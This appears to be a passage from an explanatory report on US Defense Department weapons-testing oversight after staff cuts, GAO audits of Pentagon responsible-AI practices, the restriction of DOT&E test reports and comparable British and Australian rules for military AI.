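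The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Military Times reported that some of the dropped programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload per civilian post still rose, from about two programmes before the cuts to almost four after the partial recovery, and some of those posts are administrative.

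Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. According to Military Times, they pointed in particular to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. These gaps matter for the patrol boat because whoever reviews its case for fog and jamming must be able to question whether one jammer on a test range is a fair substitute for fifty enemy jammers.

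The reorganisation also stopped work on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages DOT&E's test data. GAO found that this disrupted access to the data for about two months and that losing secure offices made classified work harder.

In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. DOT&E's staff told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests. They were describing a risk, and GAO didn't report a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the reduced office had missed.

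### Ten officials and ten AI projects

A second GAO audit, published on 14 October 2026, looked at the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The guidelines, which date from 2021, are six non-binding principles on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring a system while it operates. GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

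Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which could be a good sign, because a team that looks for risks should find some.

The survey shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are, because it covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage. If GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a rate of about 7% to 65% across all projects. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes the projects as "selected", so that range may be too narrow.

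The audit's findings about staff don't depend on the sample. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported.

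### Test reports behind a login

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military identity card, which the government issues only after a background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). These reports and a yearly GAO assessment had been the public's main sources of unclassified information about major weapons. Outsiders learned from the DOT&E reports about the 65 deficiencies in the F-35 simulator and the shortage of jammers on test ranges.

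The Pentagon's reason is that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is plausible, since one report might mention that a radar struggles in rain and another that a ship depends on that radar, and software can connect the two across thousands of pages. But the restriction probably protects future reports more than past ones, because the old reports were on a public website for years and a government that wanted copies has surely kept them.

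It may also be illegal. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cite a law requiring the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no restrictions on its distribution (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Greg Williams of POGO told Bloomberg that a 2011 law also requires the government to post such reports online. The Pentagon briefly removed the reports once before, after the September 2001 attacks, but journalists could still get printed copies.

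Publishing reports later, or without the most sensitive details, would protect current weapons better than immediate, full publication and still let outsiders see whether old faults had been fixed. Without any public reports, outsiders have to rely on leaks, court cases and accidents.

### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues that slow testing is dangerous because troops have to fight without weapons they need. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. He has also said that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". His order on DOT&E included a forecast of $300 million a year in savings.

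Critics such as Senator Jack Reed respond that a small office can't oversee so many weapons, and that troops will find the faults that testers missed. Both sides' arguments concern lives, so they can be weighed in one calculation.

Suppose that while a navy waits for the crewless boat, it sends crewed boats into the strait and loses two sailors a year. Suppose also that the new boat has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that would kill 15 people before anyone corrected it, or three deaths on average. If another year of testing were certain to find any such fault, it would prevent an average of three deaths, more than the two sailors lost by waiting, and the navy should wait. If the tests had only a 50% chance of finding it, they would prevent an average of 1.5 deaths, and the navy should send the crewless boats now. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests have more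 than a two-in-three chance of finding the fault.

This supports Hegseth's complaint about slow tests that find little, but it doesn't support removing the people who make tests better at finding faults. With fewer experts on jamming, a year of trials is less likely to expose a weakness to jamming, so the same delay improves safety less. If the navy also shortens the trials, more faults will reach the fleet.

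Neither side has published the evidence needed to settle the matter. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation by May 2026, and GAO found only a risk that faults would be missed. No failure has been confirmed, but this is only mildly reassuring because the cuts and the restricted reports both make a failure less likely to become known.

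Testing can also be made faster without weakening it. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers from the start of a programme and testing in repeated small rounds, so that engineers find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to Warren and Norcross. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University made a related point about AI, telling Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should count as the same thing, because crews can't use a machine well unless they know its limits.

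### Rules in Britain and Australia

Britain's main rules for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They apply to every defence project that includes AI, and separate what teams must do from what they should do. The ministry judges each system by how it works and whether people keep meaningful control of it, rather than keeping a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. An armed patrol boat could therefore pass or fail depending on its design.

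The cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is more honest than pretending to comply, but a project could carry the same gap for years unless someone sets a deadline. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the rules.

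Each major British defence organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). These officers are close enough to the projects to notice problems early. But they belong to the organisations whose projects they oversee, whereas DOT&E's director can report problems to Congress.

Australia's published approach is more advisory. In 2021 its Defence Science and Technology Group issued a method for ethical military AI, with a checklist, a table for rating risks and, for riskier projects, a written plan for legal and ethical assurance. The method was published as a technical report, which doesn't bind project teams by itself. Suppliers are meant to prepare the plan under their contracts, so an independent reader on the government's side is as necessary as it was for the Nimrod.
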